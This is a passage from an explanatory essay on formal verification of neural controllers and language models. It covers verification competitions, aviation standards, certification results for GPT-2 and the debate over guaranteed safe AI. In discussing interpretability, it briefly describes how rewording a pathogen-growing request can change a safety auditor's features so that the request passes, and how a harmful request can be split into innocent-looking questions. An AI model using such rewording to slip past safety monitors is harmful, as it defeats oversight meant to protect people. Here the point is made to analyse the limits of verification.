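### How existing proposals compare

The organisers of VNN-COMP already want some of these changes. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning, compulsory proofs, stricter tests of soundness, and benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. They have also published their evaluation platform, so anyone with a suitable server can run the same kind of test. They don't suggest hardware trials, which would make little sense for a contest whose networks mostly aren't connected to a machine. They don't suggest measuring a growth factor either, but the year-on-year benchmarks would be a natural place to do it.

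A report card would be easier to introduce in the reachability competition. Sasaki and colleagues say the competition aims to show what existing tools can do, not to rank them, so there is no total score to preserve.

Aviation regulators start from the product instead of the tool. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, a report on how proofs could support the approval of machine learning in aircraft. Its example is a network that estimates how much longer a bearing will last. Desired properties include that the estimate shouldn't change much when sensor readings change slightly, and that it should fall as signs of damage increase. Both are useful for a maintenance aid, but neither involves a closed loop.

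The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in early 2025. It covers the development process, including how a company sets requirements and manages training data. Such a standard could make a report card part of the evidence for approval. It would also fill a gap in the benchmarks, which seldom trace a specification back to a hazard. But a company can follow a good process and still produce a controller that no tool can verify.

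In a smaller effort reported by Cordeiro and colleagues, a working group is preparing a version of the ONNX network file format for safety-related systems. Defining each operation precisely would make it easier to know which network a proof is about.

### From controllers to language models

If a tool passed all these tests on machines with 100 state variables, engineers could verify many controllers that they cannot verify today. The result would show much less about a general AI system such as a language model. A controller's designers know roughly how its plant moves and what range each input can take. A language model's closed loop includes the people who read its answers and the programs that act on them, and nobody has equations of motion for those.

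The inputs are harder to describe as well. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would have to try every prompt in the worst case, because the only bad prompt could be the last one it tries. The alternative is to define the permitted prompts by a rule, such as a grammar, and reason about all of them together.

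Someone still has to choose the rule. Cordeiro and colleagues note that, for most networks, nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs that will occur in use. Researchers usually substitute small regions around the training examples, but a user's question to a language model may fall far outside those regions.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* gives several reasons why limiting how quickly the model's output can change anywhere is a poor shortcut. The limit applies to distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, not differences between texts. It becomes looser with each layer, and it prevents attention from switching sharply between tokens, which the model needs to do to follow an algorithm.

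Attention is also hard to verify. In this step, a transformer, the type of network behind language models, computes how strongly each token should influence the others. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point to attention's dot products, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Interval bounds do not capture this shared dependence, just as they did not for ReLU(x) − x.

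### What current proofs about transformers cover

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, reduce this error by keeping the products as polynomials. They also use the fact that a token's attention weights add up to 1. In one of their examples, the weights on three tokens lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. These ranges alone would allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the lower limits add up to 1, so every weight must be at its lower limit, and the first weight is 0.2 larger than the second.

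The researchers applied the method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and know of no earlier end-to-end verification at that size. The properties concern stability, such as whether the model's next token, or the token that receives the most attention, stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. These changes are only 3 to 7 percent as large as the smallest change from swapping one token for another. The original prompt is therefore the only real prompt of its length in the certified set, and running the model on it once would give the answer.

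The end-to-end results aren't full proofs either, because they rely on an error estimate from sampled points. Zhang and colleagues double this estimate for GPT-2 as a precaution. They describe all their certified results as sound, and an extensive search for counterexamples on GPT-2 and a smaller model found none, but sampling can still miss the worst case. The method also has trouble with larger models. On a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, it certified 41 percent of cases, at about 45 minutes per sample, while a search found no violation in 91 percent of cases.

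*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies the simpler networks that researchers use as stand-ins for parts of a language model. A stand-in has features with readable labels, which a safety auditor might use to judge a request. In one example, the active features for a sentence are about growing a pathogen. When a word is replaced with a synonym, the active features are about workplace culture instead, and the auditor would let the request through.

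Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound how far the stand-in for each layer of GPT-2 can differ from that layer. Their sets come from real rewordings of a sentence, which makes them more meaningful than tiny changes to an embedding. But verifiers can't yet follow such a set through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff draw a new set at each layer around activations from sampled sentences. A rewording outside the sample could fall outside that set.

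Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind lowered the proved limit on its error by about 90 percent. The reported reduction in volume, by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹, reflects the same roughly tenfold narrowing in each of 768 dimensions. The verifier proved that two or three of the 20 strongest features for a sentence survive rewording, but could not prove this for the rest. GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording may partly explain this, since its next-token prediction changes for 21 percent of single-synonym replacements.

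Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a full model by proving that the outputs of each block of layers fit inside the input set of the next block. Mandal and colleagues linked the stages of spacecraft docking in a similar way. The sets the verifier can handle are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's sixth layer.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) narrows the claim to be verified. Its method extracts the part of a model that performs one task, limits the prompts and candidate next tokens to finite lists, and uses a solver to check statements about that part. A solver can't practically handle all of GPT-2 directly, and the paper doesn't aim to verify whole models.

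None of these results shows that a model's output is harmless, because a proof that the next token stays the same is just as valid when the token belongs to dangerous advice. Verification may extend to larger models, and NeuralSAT's developers have proposed a method aimed at them, called ZonoGPT. But to prove that a model never helps anyone grow a pathogen, researchers would also need a mathematical definition of "helps" that covers every wording, every language and every way of splitting the request into innocent-looking questions.

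### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around such definitions. The plan needs a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. People could then rely on a system whose reasoning they don't understand, as long as they understood the statement that was proved and trusted the proof checker.

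The world model can express uncertainty as probabilities, or as ranges like the ones for wind and sensor error in the crosswind proof. The guarantee can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out entirely. Dalrymple and colleagues describe weaker and stronger versions of each part, so a developer could start with a modest guarantee and improve it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) created a programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue the idea, with Dalrymple as its director.

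Andrew Dickson disputes the plan in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that the most serious threats involve parts of the world nobody can describe accurately enough in symbols. To prove that a DNA-making machine can't produce anything dangerous, people would have to predict what each sequence does in a human body. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. People would also have to keep inspecting the machine, because someone could alter it after the proof.

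Both sides accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model, but they disagree about whether anyone can write a good enough model and specification for the dangers that matter most.

A supporter of guarantees could answer the DNA example with a narrower claim, that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list. A verifier could probably check that without a model of the human body. Safety would then depend on experts' judgement about which sequences to list, and they would have to study a new medicine before adding it. This may be a good way to run a DNA-making machine, but the proof would not show that the listed sequences are safe.

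Wider ranges in the world model involve a similar trade-off. They make the world model more likely to be true, but they give the verifier more cases to rule out. For a language model, a range wide enough to include everything readers might do with an answer would probably prevent any useful answer from passing verification.

Research on controllers gives each side some support. Ivanov and colleagues' model of their hallway was fairly accurate except where the laser met reflective surfaces, and a hallway is much simpler than a human body or a conversation. Farrell and colleagues still list unpredictable environments and black-box components among the main difficulties in verifying autonomous systems. Abate notes that checking a certificate uses full knowledge of the model, while engineers know an AI component only through its inputs and outputs. On the other side, the crosswind and lane-keeping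 proofs hold for unlimited time and rest on few assumptions, which an engineer can measure on a real car.

The approach therefore looks most promising for machines that do a narrow job in surroundings people can measure and partly control. For these machines, flight trials with published predictions would test the disputed step directly by showing how often real conditions fall outside the model. Nobody has proposed an equivalent test for a model of everything a language model's users might do.

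### Proofs written by AI

AI has weakened one old objection to formal verification, that it takes too much human labour. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose 8,700 lines of code needed about 165,000 lines of proof. Verifying the kernel again after adding one feature took about a person-year.

Donaldson had largely given up on formal proofs in favour of randomised testing because the proofs didn't scale to real software. Donaldson reconsidered after quickly completing a sizeable proof with the help of language models, despite having no previous experience with the proof language Lean. Lean checked every step, so readers don't have to trust the language model. Ladner and Althoff also used AI to write their paper's proofs in Lean.

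For neural controllers, most of the work in a proof is computation, and a language model doesn't reduce the number of boxes just by writing faster. It could still help, for example by proposing certificates, as in LLM2Cert, or writing the verifier, as with Vibecheck. The largest gain would come from finding structure. In the rotated pendulum test, an AI system that discovered the rotation and proved that the pendulums are independent would replace 3 million boxes with 72. If a network has no such structure, the worst-case results of Froese and colleagues apply to AI-written proofs too.

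A proof checker also does not check whether the statement being proved is the right one. It would accept a valid proof that the pendulum meets its one-second specification, even if the pendulum falls over later. In Donaldson's experience, specifications are harder to write than advocates of formal methods have suggested, and a subtle flaw in a definition can make a theorem false as stated. The checker can catch a false theorem, but it can't detect when a true theorem is about the wrong property. AI can draft specifications and world models too, but only people and experiments can show whether the drafts match reality.

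Donaldson's next project, the ARIA-funded Keystone, will use AI and proof assistants to build verified software, especially the software that runs language models for their users. The specification for this software looks manageable. For example, it might require that one user's data never appears in another user's answer, or that the server returns exactly what the model computed. These properties would be worth proving, but they would also hold for a model that gives dangerous advice.
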